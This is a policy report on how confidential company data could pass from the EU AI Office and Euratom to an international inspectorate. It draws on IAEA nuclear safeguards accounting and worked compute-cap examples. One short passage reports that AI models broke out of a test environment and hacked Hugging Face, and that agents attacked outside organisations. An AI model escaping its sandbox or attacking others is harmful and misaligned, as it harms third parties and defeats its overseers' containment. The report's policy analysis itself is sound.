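# Confidentiality and onward transfer of company data from regional regulators to an international inspectorate

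## The chain from company to regional regulator to international inspectorate

Companies give regulators a lot of information that the public never sees. In the European Union, the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, can now demand information from the developers of the most capable AI models, such as how they trained a model or what their safety tests found. If states one day agreed on limits to AI and set up an international inspectorate to check compliance, the inspectorate would need some of the same information and could get it most easily from the regulator that already has it. This would be an onward transfer, in which an authority passes information it received from a company to another body.

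No international inspectorate for AI exists as of December 2026. The nuclear industry has had one for decades, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Operators of nuclear plants in the EU report to the European Commission, which reports to the IAEA. The Commission is the regional regulator in this chain, meaning a body above the state with powers over companies in several countries.

The people at each link have conflicting concerns. Inspectors need evidence they can trust, and they have reason to doubt a record that two other organisations have already handled. The company wants to protect its secrets, and every new reader might reveal them. The regulator's officials hold the data, but secrecy law restricts what they may do with it.

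International inspectors get company data through the regional regulator partly because an international body has no authority over a private firm unless states grant it, while the regulator already has statutory authority and can impose fines. The company also avoids answering the same questions twice. But an inspectorate that relies on a regulator sees only what the regulator thought to ask for, and it inherits any mistake the regulator failed to catch.

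### Euratom, the IAEA and the AI Office

Six western European states founded Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, by a treaty signed in Rome in 1957, and all EU members now belong to it. It is legally separate from the EU but shares the EU's institutions, so the Commission does its daily work. That work includes safeguards, the accounting, reporting and inspection that verify that nobody diverts nuclear material from its declared, peaceful use. Euratom's safeguards service is a full regional regulator because Commission inspectors visit the plants and operators must report directly to the Commission.

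The IAEA, based in Vienna and also dating from 1957, checks whether states keep their promises about nuclear material. Its agreements are with states or groups of states, and it learns about companies while checking on governments. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) sorts the agency's evidence into what states report, what the agency gathers itself (mostly by inspection) and everything else, from news articles to tips that one state volunteers about another. Analysts compare all three and reach a conclusion about each state roughly once a year. For instance, the agency compares a plant's inventory list, which gives the type, quantity, form and location of its nuclear material, with what inspectors found on site. Data that arrive through a regulator belong with the state reports, and they are much more useful to the agency when it can check them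 against independent evidence.

The AI Office is much younger. It enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms build into their products. The strictest duties apply to the most advanced of these models, which may pose "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical or biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control as examples. The Office can request information and access to a model for testing. It can also require a provider to reduce a risk, have a model withdrawn from the market, or fine the provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover, according to the Commission.

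The unit that holds these large powers had only 36 people in July 2026, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the policy group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030. Headcount directly affects onward transfer. Before sending a file, staff have to read it, decide which parts are sensitive and check that the rest is correct, and they are also supposed to supervise the companies.

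### The legal vocabulary

A *trade secret* is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The mixture of data that a company trains its model on and the techniques its engineers use to keep thousands of chips busy at once could both qualify. Unlike a patent, a trade secret loses its protection once it is generally published. A court can punish whoever disclosed it and order damages, but competitors will still have the information.

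*Firm data* means any non-public information that a regulator obtains from a company, whether or not a court would consider it a trade secret. For example, a description of an unrepaired security hole may have no commercial value, but the company might still want to protect it because an attacker could use it.

*Professional secrecy* is the legal duty of officials not to disclose protected information they learned in their work. For EU staff, the duty comes from the EU's founding treaties and continues after they leave the job. Article 78 of the AI Act adds further confidentiality rules. Professional secrecy binds the official, not everyone who later receives the document. Once a file reaches an inspector in another organisation, the Commission cannot discipline that inspector, and the file's protection depends on the other organisation's rules.

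*Originator control* is a rule that whoever supplied information must agree before the recipient passes it on. Intelligence services follow it when they ask an ally for permission before showing the ally's report to anyone else. The rule is simple between two parties but awkward in a chain of three, because it is unclear who the originator is. The company wrote the training log, but the inspectorate received it from the Commission, and the government of the country where the data centre stands may think it has a say as well. The drafters of the rule decide who can refuse a transfer when they define "originator".

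### Leaks and vetoes

A transfer can fail in two ways. In a *leak*, information reaches someone who is not entitled to it, whether through theft or because an inspector describes a company's methods to officials back home. In a *veto*, the inspectorate does not receive information it needs because a company, a state or the regional regulator has stopped it or can delay it indefinitely. Delay counts because evidence goes out of date. The most capable models take months to train, so a record that arrives two years late may describe a model that its developer has already replaced.

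An invented case shows how the two pull against each other. Suppose that states agree to a cap on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Let the cap be 10^26 FLOP, a figure that had emerged as a threshold for extra scrutiny when Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, surveyed the field. Training compute is roughly

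number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds of training,

where utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach. A European company tells the AI Office that it trained a model on 20,000 chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), that each chip peaks at 10^15 operations per second, and that utilisation averaged 40%. The total is about 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP, comfortably under the cap. At 60% utilisation, though, the same chips over the same 100 days would have performed about 1.04 × 10^26, and the company would have broken the agreement.

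The verdict therefore depends on utilisation, which the company would hate a rival to see because it measures how well its engineers use expensive hardware. The logs that prove the figure would reveal even more to a rival.

If the AI Office sends the full logs, inspectors can check the sum, but they can also learn the company's methods, and some inspectors come from countries that are home to its competitors. If the company objects, the drafters of the agreement may give it a right of consent, so that no data is transferred unless it agrees. This sharply reduces the risk of a leak. However, a company that ran at 60% will then refuse, and an honest company with a clever method may refuse too, and the inspectorate can't tell the two refusals apart. Removing the right of consent makes cheating easier to catch but exposes the honest company again.

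Sending only the total, such as "6.9 × 10^25", would reveal little to a rival, so nobody would bother to block the transfer. It would also tell the inspectorate little, because a false total would look just as plausible. A transfer that arrives on time and without objection can still amount to a veto if it contains too little information to answer the inspectorate's question. The leak-or-veto test therefore has to check whether the inspectorate received the information it needed, rather than how many files were sent.

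The conflict between preventing leaks and giving inspectors enough evidence comes partly from assuming that they must hold a copy of whatever they check. If they can test a claim without taking the records away, a safeguard against leaks need not deprive them of as much evidence.

Officials will worry more about leaking company data than about blocking its transfer. A leak is permanent and can end a career, while a veto can be lifted later, at least in theory, and officials are rarely blamed for one. An official who delays a request for six months appears careful. Unless the rules counter this bias, a regulator's staff working under professional secrecy will probably err on the side of not sending the data.

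### Where things stand in December 2026

Companies in the EU already send data to their regional regulator, the AI Office. Providers of the most advanced models have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, and during the first year they gave the AI Office information in what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. The office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of these models, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, each headed "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, according to Mätzler.

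According to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026), more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received the requests. The questions covered safety, security and how the companies train their models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also lists copyright compliance.

In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that by October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had attacked outside organisations. The Commission then asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.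 Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises those questions and a remark by Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, that such incidents are often international. The answers are company data that an inspectorate would very likely want.

The answers may not be reliable. Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders in which several civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties under the Act rest on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results. Without it, the Commission would be passing company claims to an international inspectorate without being able to verify them.

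The international inspectorate at the end of this chain does not exist. Krawec describes a confidential "Hardware Inventory Report", in which developers or data centre operators would list every chip, server and storage unit for a central authority, much as nuclear plants list their material. Krawec considers the idea sound but hard to carry out for now, because no organisation has the power to demand such a list.

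Many people have proposed an international body to oversee AI. Belfield's International AI Agency comes closest to the three-link chain, since it would monitor domestic regulatory regimes. Under a companion agreement, states without a certified regime could not import advanced chips. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, describes a body that knows where the biggest data centres are and can inspect them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict the scale of AI training, and they give verification a major role because the parties do not trust each other. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, propose a milder agency that would support common standards and offer a trusted forum for sharing information about frontier risks. They name no power to inspect,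 so company data might still reach the agency, but it would have little means of checking them.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also called for an international organisation, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. The broadest appeal from governments came in September 2026, when leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the Commission, asked UN members to consider a new body to set standards and verify compliance. Canada has been pressing for its own version, a Technology Stability Board. On 3 December its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that something must be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

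The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign the September appeal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The American absence may be the most awkward for onward transfer, because OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies the Commission has questioned most closely, are both American. If the signatories founded an inspectorate anyway, some of the first files it requested from Brussels would concern companies whose own government had never agreed to the inspectorate.

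## How Euratom passes operators' data to the IAEA

The European Commission has been sending nuclear operators' data to the IAEA for almost fifty years. Operators report to the Commission under the Euratom Treaty and a detailed regulation, the latest version of which is *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025). The Commission then reports to the IAEA under an agreement that Euratom, seven of its member states and the agency signed in Brussels in April 1973. Specialists call the agreement INFCIRC/193, after its IAEA document number, and its text is in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (1973).

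The 1973 agreement took effect in February 1977 and now covers the 26 EU members without nuclear weapons. France, which has them, has a separate agreement. An equally binding protocol to the 1973 agreement sets out how reports reach the IAEA. The parties added it because Euratom already had its own inspectors and accounts, and they wanted to avoid duplicating work.

### From the plant to the Commission

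A hypothetical factory makes reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium containing 4% uranium-235, compared with 0.7% in natural uranium. Under Article 78 of the Euratom Treaty, its operator must declare the plant's "basic technical characteristics" to the Commission. Article 79 requires operating records good enough to account for all the nuclear material. The Commission's regulation sets the deadlines and forms. The operator of a new plant must complete the declaration at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives. The questionnaire for a reactor has 59 numbered items, including the postal address, a diagram of the core and the accuracy of the measuring equipment.

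The operator must also tell its national authorities what it has sent, but they cannot hold the report back. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the Commission, stresses in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026) that operators owe their reporting duty directly to the Commission and that member states have no right to intervene.

The regulation also gives the operator no right to refuse onward transfer. Article 32 provides that the Commission "may transmit" the information it obtains to the IAEA. Article 8(a) of the IAEA agreement makes this a duty for information about nuclear material and about plant features relevant to safeguards, which the Commission "shall" provide.

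Before accounting starts, the Commission divides each plant into *material balance areas*, which set the boundaries of the accounts. The operator can measure everything that enters or leaves an area and can take stock of what is inside. We assume here that the fuel factory is a single area.

### The three accounting reports

The *inventory change report* works much like a monthly bank statement. Suppose the factory starts March with 10,000 kg of low-enriched uranium on its books. Two cylinders holding 3,000 kg arrive, five finished fuel assemblies holding 2,500 kg leave, and 5 kg goes into the waste store. The *book inventory*, meaning what should be there according to the records, is then

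10,000 + 3,000 − 2,500 − 5 = 10,495 kg.

The operator has until 15 April to send this to the Commission. It must send a report even for a month in which no nuclear material moved.

Each movement gets a coded line. In the forms annexed to the Commission's regulation, RD stands for a receipt from elsewhere in the EU, SD for a shipment and TW for a transfer to retained waste. Weights are in grams, and lines for enriched uranium also give the weight of the fissile isotope, so the two cylinders would appear as 3,000,000 g of uranium and 120,000 g of uranium-235. Other fields give the batch name, the chemical form, the type of container and whether the operator measured or estimated the weight. An operator who finds a mistake files a deletion and a replacement, each referring to the faulty line, so the original entry remains traceable. These forms apply from 16 October 2028, and until then operators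 continue to use those from the previous regulation, of 2005.

The operator takes a physical inventory once every calendar year, no more than 14 months after the previous one, and records each batch separately in the *physical inventory listing*. The factory might find 6,000 kg in four cylinders, 1,700 kg of powder in drums, 532 kg of pellets and 2,000 kg in four finished assemblies, a total of 10,232 kg. An inspector can pick a drum from the list, find it and weigh it.

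The *material balance report* compares the stocktaking with the books. Both documents are due within 30 days of the count. For the whole year between two stocktakings, the factory's balance might look like this:

| Entry | Low-enriched uranium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Beginning physical inventory | 9,800 |
| Receipts | +36,000 |
| Shipments | −35,500 |
| Transfers to waste | −60 |
| Ending book inventory | 10,240 |
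| Ending physical inventory | 10,232 |
| Material unaccounted for | −8 |

*Material unaccounted for* is the physical inventory minus the book inventory. The missing 8 kg may have stuck to the inside of pipes or may never have existed, since every weighing has some error. If the year's measurement errors have a standard deviation of 20 kg, a gap of 8 kg is unremarkable, but one of 80 kg would need a very good explanation. Under Article 30 of the IAEA agreement, the agency's technical conclusion for each area is the amount of material unaccounted for, with its limits of accuracy.

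The Commission's regulation subtracts the book inventory from the physical inventory, so a shortfall of 8 appears as −8. The 1973 agreement describes the difference in the opposite order, and someone who followed its wording literally would write +8. Article 9 of the Protocol helps prevent this confusion by requiring the Commission and the IAEA to agree on the form and format of the reports in advance.

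Besides forwarding the reports, the Commission must keep central accounts and carry out "technical and accounting control and analysis" under Article 6 of the Protocol. Central accounts let it compare different operators' reports. The enrichment plant that supplied the two cylinders also files a report, and the fuel factory has to use the supplier's batch name for what it receives, so the Commission can match the two entries. If the supplier reported 3,000 kg and the factory measured 2,998 kg, the Commission would see the 2 kg difference. To hide a whole cylinder, the factory would need the supplier to file a matching false report.

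After these checks, the Commission sends the IAEA inventory change reports every month, and balance reports and listings after each stocktaking. If an unusual incident suggests a loss above an agreed limit, the Commission must send a special report without delay. Twice a year the IAEA returns a statement of the book inventory it has calculated for each area, which reveals any divergence between the two sets of accounts.

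### Designs, advance lists and inspectors' papers

The IAEA also receives information about the design of each plant. Under Article 43 of the IAEA agreement, this covers the plant's purpose, capacity and location; its general layout and the flow of nuclear material through it; features that matter for accounting, containment and surveillance; and the accounting procedures. The Commission collects this information on a questionnaire agreed with the IAEA, and the two bodies examine the answers jointly. Designs that the Commission regards as particularly sensitive can stay on the Commission's premises, where the IAEA examines them.

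Article 46 allows the parties, at the request of the Commission or the state, to protect a secret production step by drawing a special material balance area around it. If 500 kg of powder enters the area, and 499 kg of pellets and 1 kg of scrap leave it, the account balances without any description of the step itself.

The reported quantities help determine how much inspection a plant is likely to receive. The agreement converts low-enriched uranium like the factory's into *effective kilograms* by multiplying its weight by the square of its enrichment, so 35,500 kg at 4% becomes 35,500 × 0.04² = 56.8. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For a fuel factory of this type, the ceiling on routine inspection is 100 inspector-days a year plus 0.4 for each effective kilogram of inventory or annual throughput, whichever is greater. If the factory normally ships 35,500 kg a year,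 the ceiling is about 123 inspector-days. The agency must also take account of the Commission's own inspections, which can reduce the figure.

Article 17 of the Protocol requires the Commission to send the IAEA an advance statement of the numbers, types and contents of the items that Commission inspectors will check. The IAEA uses this statement and statistical sampling to decide whether its own inspectors should attend. After the inspection, under Article 21, the Commission gives the IAEA its working papers if IAEA inspectors were present and an inspection report if they were not.

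With these papers, the IAEA sees the regional regulator's results and some of how it reached them. This partly addresses the concern that an inspectorate must trust records that others have already handled. Under Article 3, the agency must also make independent measurements, and under Article 81, its inspection effort depends partly on how promptly and accurately the Commission has reported.

Much of a company's data stays at the plant. The operator keeps the raw measurements, calibration data and shipping documents, and inspectors read them on site to see whether the reports match. The Commission's regulation requires operators to keep these records for as long as the material is there and normally for at least five years afterwards. The IAEA can therefore check a reported 3,000 kg against the weighing records without keeping its own archive of every weighing in Europe.

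### What the IAEA may ask for and whom it may tell

Under the minimum-information rule in Article 8(b) of the IAEA agreement, the agency may ask for only "the minimum amount of information and data" that it needs to do its job. Information about plants is limited to the minimum necessary for safeguarding the nuclear material. The agency may therefore ask for the weight of uranium in a batch, but not the price the customer paid for it.

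A rule this general could cause a dispute over every request. The agreement avoids most of these disputes by listing the contents of each report and leaving the finer detail to "Subsidiary Arrangements", technical documents that the Commission and the agency can change without amending the agreement. The parties negotiate the minimum information required when they write the form, and the operator then fills it in.

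Article 6 controls what happens next. The IAEA must "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" and other confidential information that comes to its knowledge. It may not publish information obtained in connection with the agreement or communicate it to "any State, organisation or person". There are two exceptions:

- The agency may give specific information about the agreement's implementation to its Board of Governors and to staff who need it for their official safeguards duties, but only to the extent necessary for the agency to fulfil its responsibilities under the agreement.
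- It may publish summarised information on nuclear material if the Board so decides and the states directly concerned, or Euratom where the matter concerns it, agree.

The exception for staff is easy to defend. The exception for the Board is harder to defend because the Board consists of government representatives, and some of those governments have nuclear industries that compete with Europe's. Article 6 limits what the Board receives to what the task requires, but limited company data can still reach other states through the Board.

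Operators' data may reach more recipients if the IAEA's Board finds that the agency cannot verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Article 19 of the agreement then allows the Board to act. According to Mildenstein, its options include reporting non-compliance to all IAEA members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The agreement does not specify how much operator data such a report could contain.

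The second exception is a form of originator control in which the states and Euratom count as the originators. The IAEA needs their agreement before it publishes a summary, but not that of the company that wrote the original report.

The Commission has confidentiality duties of its own. Recital 13 of its regulation applies its two 2015 decisions on security in the Commission and on EU classified information, without prejudice to Euratom's 1958 secrecy regulation. Under recital 14, the Commission "should make every effort to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets" and other confidential information. Recitals explain a law but do not create obligations alone. Article 40 makes the security rules binding, but no article repeats the promise to make every effort. An operator whose secrets were disclosed would therefore do better to rely on the security rules and on officials'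 general duty of professional secrecy.

### The Additional Protocol and the "information broker"

These reports cover only nuclear material that operators have declared. If a government built a secret second plant and left it out, the accounts would still balance. The discovery of a clandestine weapons programme in Iraq helped expose this weakness, and in 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model protocol that gave the agency wider rights. Euratom and its members signed their version in September 1998, and it took effect in April 2004. The text is available as the Centre for International Law's *1998 Protocol Additional to the Agreement* (1998).

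Article 2 divides the new declarations between the states and Euratom, for which the Commission acts:

| Who declares | Main subjects |
|---|---|
| Each state | Nuclear fuel research that uses no nuclear material; the scale of certain listed activities; exports of listed equipment; plans for the next ten years |
| The Commission | Uranium and thorium mines and concentration plants; raw uranium and thorium not yet pure enough for fuel; material exempt from safeguards |
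| Both | Every building on a nuclear site, with a map; the location and further processing of certain waste that is no longer under safeguards |

The division of reporting duties roughly follows the Commission's existing powers. The Commission already supervises nuclear material, so it reports on mines and raw uranium, while governments report on research plans and equipment exports. Most declarations must be updated by 15 May each year, but states report equipment exports every quarter.

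Mildenstein calls Euratom "a mere information broker" in this area. It stands between the member states and the IAEA and takes no active part in the agency's checking. Some governments have used side letters to delegate part of their reporting to the Commission, but Mildenstein thinks this does not change its subordinate role. She adds that lawyers can argue either way about whether the Euratom Treaty would allow the Commission to search for undeclared material itself.

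This difference matters a lot for onward transfer. When the Commission sends on the fuel factory's monthly report, it has compared the report with the supplier's figures and can send inspectors to the plant. If a government delegates the reporting of its equipment exports, the Commission has no comparable accounts to check the list against. Forwarding the list through the Commission still adds another reader who might leak it and another point where it might be delayed. The inspectorate gets the convenience of a single point of contact, but this does little to make the data more reliable.

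### How an IAEA discovery led to a Euratom warning

On 10 June 2021 the European Commission issued a warning to a Portuguese nuclear research centre, the Campus Tecnológico e Nuclear (CTN) of the Instituto Superior Técnico. *Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802* (2021) lists two failures: CTN had not given the Commission a correct and complete declaration of its technical characteristics on time, and it had not maintained a reliable accounting system that could report its complete inventory of nuclear material.

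The published summary of the decision does not mention the IAEA, but Mildenstein cites the decision in a footnote to an account of an IAEA inspection in an unnamed member state. The inspectors used *complementary access*, the Additional Protocol's right to visit places beyond the usual inspection points, and found undeclared nuclear material. The operator had earlier reported it as used up, discarded to the environment or transferred to waste, but it was still on the site, in inadequate storage. Mildenstein thinks this was arguably not a case of diversion, and blames the operator's unreliable accounts.

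Ordinary accounting can miss material that is wrongly recorded as discharged. Suppose the operator of the fuel factory writes off a 5 kg drum as waste discharged to the environment, but the drum is really in a shed. The book inventory falls by 5 kg. At the next stocktaking nobody lists the drum, because the records show it as gone, so the physical inventory is also 5 kg lower and material unaccounted for is zero. The Commission could check the arithmetic and still send the IAEA a wrong report, because finding the error requires someone to look in the shed.

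The IAEA passed on its findings but took no enforcement measures against the member state. The Commission, which had the power to act against the operator, ordered CTN to correct the failures as soon as possible, report within three months on what it had done, and prevent a repetition. A warning is the mildest sanction in Article 83 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016). The next is withdrawing benefits such as financial or technical assistance, and the most severe are placing a plant under administration and withdrawing its nuclear material. Mildenstein lists eight earlier sanctions, all between 1990 and 2006, seven of them warnings.

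This case is a good argument for sharing information in both directions between the Commission and the IAEA. The IAEA exposed the error through its right of access, and the Commission had legal power over the organisation that made it. Article 10 of the Additional Protocol requires the IAEA to report the results of its enquiries into questions and inconsistencies to the state and, where appropriate, to the Commission, within 30 days of establishing them. If the secrecy of inspection results had prevented the IAEA from telling the Commission what it found, the accounts might have stayed wrong.

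### What an AI channel could copy

The forms are probably the easiest part to borrow. An AI version could have one line for each delivery of chips and one for each large training run, with fields for dates, location, number of chips and declared training compute. Fixed fields reduce leaks because a box for a number leaves no room for an engineer to describe how the company achieved it. Requiring the same form every month also gives officials less opportunity to veto a transfer out of excess caution, because they do not have to decide each time whether sending it is wise.

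An AI agreement would also need both provisions found in the nuclear channel, a "may" in EU law that permits the transfer and a "shall" in a treaty that requires it. If EU law only permitted the AI Office to pass information on, the Office could decline whenever a company complained. If a treaty required the transfer but EU law did not permit it, officials would be in an even worse position, since they would have to break either the treaty or their secrecy rules. No treaty creates such a duty for AI today.

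Chips suit this sort of accounting better than uranium in one respect, because they can be counted exactly. A data centre that starts the year with 20,000 chips, receives 5,000 and scraps 300 should have 24,700. If inspectors find 24,690, ten chips are missing, and the operator can't attribute the difference to measurement error. The manufacturer's sales records provide a second source, as the enrichment plant's shipping report does for the fuel factory. An inspectorate could also weight chips by performance, as effective kilograms weight uranium by enrichment, so that it spends less time on old hardware.

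### Where uranium and AI differ

Counting chips does not show how they were used. In the earlier example of a compute cap, the 20,000 chips would provide 48 million chip-hours over 100 days. Whether the company broke the cap depended on utilisation, but a perfect chip inventory would be the same at 40% utilisation as at 60%. Nobody can go back and measure last month's chip-hours. Uranium that an operator entered in the wrong column usually still exists, as it did in Portugal, but a computation leaves only the records that someone chose to keep.

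Trained models fit the scheme even less well, because a thief can copy a model's weights (the numbers set during training) and leave the original in place. The company's inventory would still balance, whereas the theft of 8 kg of uranium would leave a factory's inventory 8 kg short.

The Commission also had a working safeguards system, with inspectors who visited plants, before it began reporting to the IAEA. The AI Office still relies largely on companies' own declarations. Until it can test them, it would be closer to an information broker, as the Commission is under the Additional Protocol, than to a keeper of central accounts.

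Location was also a simpler matter for Euratom than it is for a regulator of AI companies. Nuclear plants stand on member states' territory, and where a foreign company controls one, Article 41 of the Commission's regulation requires the local management to fulfil every obligation. But an American developer can train a model in Texas and sell access to it in Europe without having anyone in Europe who holds the records.

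Euratom's safeguards rules change slowly. The 1973 agreement took almost four years to enter into force, and the Additional Protocol took more than five. The 2005 reporting regulation lasted twenty years, and some of its forms will remain in use until 2028. This pace is tolerable for uranium, because its properties don't change, but an AI reporting form that took five years to agree would probably cover training methods that developers had abandoned.

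The most serious difference for confidentiality is how much a competitor could learn from the figures themselves. A competitor who learned that the fuel factory held 10,232 kg of uranium could guess something about its order book, but would be no better at making fuel. With AI, the figure the inspectorate needs may be the one the company wants to hide, as utilisation was in the compute example. The minimum-information rule would still help, but only once states had decided what they wanted to verify. The IAEA's accounts are designed to answer a fairly stable question, which is whether all the declared material is still there. For AI, verifying a limit on training compute would require quite different data from verifying a ban on certain dangerous capabilities, and states have not agreed on either.

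## Choosing which model and compute data to send

The data an AI inspectorate needs depend on what states ask it to check. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job into verifying that declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules and verifying that no large use has gone undeclared. The AI Office can collect a good deal of data about declared uses but much less that would expose an undeclared one, mainly because the AI Act regulates models that companies bring to the European market, not the chips that train them.

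### An example training run

Suppose a company trains a language model on 100,000 chips in a single EU data centre. Each chip peaks at 10^15 FLOP per second, utilisation averages 40%, and the run lasts 90 days (7.776 million seconds). The training compute is

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

The model is trained on 3 × 10^13 tokens, which are short pieces of text. Suppose also that a treaty allows training runs above 10^26 FLOP but requires states to report every one to the inspectorate. This run uses about three times that much compute.

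### What the AI Office can obtain today

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will. The example run passes 10^25 FLOP on its third day and 10^26 on its 29th, but a company that has booked 100,000 chips for three months knows before the run starts that it will pass the threshold. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) discusses a proposal to set the notification point at the moment a company commits resources to the main training run. The notice must contain enough information to show that the model meets the condition, so the AI Office should at least receive an estimate of the compute.

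The EU threshold is a tenth of the invented treaty's, which leaves a comfortable margin. That margin may not last, because the European Commission is reviewing the EU figure, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. If the Commission raised it above 10^26, some runs that the treaty covers would no longer trigger an EU notice.

The technical documentation is much more detailed. The AI Act's *Annex XI* requires every provider of a general-purpose model to record the model's architecture and number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), the source of the training data and the number of data points, the compute and time used to train it, and its energy consumption. Providers of models with systemic risk must add their evaluation methods and results and, where applicable, describe their adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave.

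The provider keeps the Code of Practice's *Model Documentation Form*, which marks which items are for the AI Office, for national authorities or for firms that build on the model. The AI Office receives its items only on request, whereas the Commission receives Euratom's accounts every month without asking. An inspectorate that relied on the AI Office would therefore have no comparable stream of data.

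Providers submit safety reports under the Code of Practice, a voluntary document they can follow to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Most providers of the most advanced models have signed it, according to the European Commission. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to report to the AI Office on how they have assessed and reduced each model's risks. The Act also requires these providers to report serious incidents. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act, according to Euractiv.

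For anything else, the Commission can send an information request under Article 91 of the Act. Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the August 2026 requests covered how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The answers on theft would be useful to someone trying to steal a model because they describe the companies' defences.

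Article 91 lets the AI Office request documentation that the Act already requires and additional information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" with it. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose. The AI Office therefore could not demand a chip count merely because a treaty body wanted one.

Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also opened a whistleblower tool. An employee's tip might be the best evidence of an undeclared run that the Office ever receives, but forwarding it would be dangerous because a few technical details could be enough for the employer to identify the sender.

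### Chips, sites, cloud customers and unreleased models

Annex XI has no field for the number or location of chips. The AI Office could try to interpret the phrase "other relevant details related to the training" broadly enough to cover both. A company's lawyers would probably object, and a treaty should not depend on the outcome of that dispute.

Article 91 of the AI Act applies only to model providers. A cloud company that rents out 100,000 chips but develops no model of its own does not have to answer requests under it, even though its invoices show who used the chips and for how long. The AI Act therefore does not give the AI Office a list of the customers who rent the largest clusters.

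The AI Office may also lack data on models that never reach the EU market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) uses Recital 97 to address internal use. Under that recital, the duties do not apply to a company's own model if it serves purely internal processes, is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. The boundary is unclear because the duty to notify can arise during training, long before a sale. But a company that sells a model only in Asia, or keeps it in its own research department, may have no duties to the AI Office for that model. The invented treaty would still cover the model, since its compute is the same wherever the customers are.

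Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would start by tracking chips, which they think is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain has only a few companies. Developers can spread one training run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that a large run might be split among clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so an inspectorate may have to watch fairly small data centres too. Twenty such clusters would have 100,000 chips, as many as the example run.

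### What the EU's data centre database adds

The EU already collects some of the missing information, for environmental reasons. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment report to a European database every year. They give the site's name, owner, operator, municipality, installed power, floor area and data traffic, and the energy its computing equipment used.

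If each AI chip needs 1.4 kW, including its share of the server's power, 500 kW supports about 360 chips. The database should therefore cover every EU site large enough to interest an inspectorate, including the clusters of 5,000 chips, which would draw 7 MW. The example run would draw 140 MW.

Location and power are useful, but the rest of the database is a poor guide to AI training. Operators report by 15 May on the previous calendar year, so a run that ended in March 2026 would first affect the figures due in May 2027. The energy figure is a single annual total. The example run would use about 302 GWh, and the same equipment running all year would use 1,226 GWh. The database could not show whether the other 924 GWh was used to train three more models or to answer customers' questions. Operators rate server capacity with a general benchmark. The regulation refers to tables of values for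 CPUs, the ordinary processors in a server, but does not require a count of AI chips.

Tenants are also hard to identify. Many data centres rent space to customers who bring their own servers, and the regulation lets the operator gather those customers' figures through an anonymous internal system. Under a draft EU labelling scheme, a later review may add indicators of how efficiently computing equipment uses energy, according to the law firm Philip Lee, but these would not identify the tenant either.

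The Commission and the member states must keep every figure for an individual data centre confidential. Each member state can see the figures for sites on its own territory, the Commission can see them all, and the public gets national and EU totals and averages. DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a trade association for the technology industry, argued that strict protection was needed because energy and traffic figures could help attackers choose strategically important targets. The industry also has commercial reasons to want secrecy, but the security argument is plausible, since a site that draws 140 MW probably contains something valuable.

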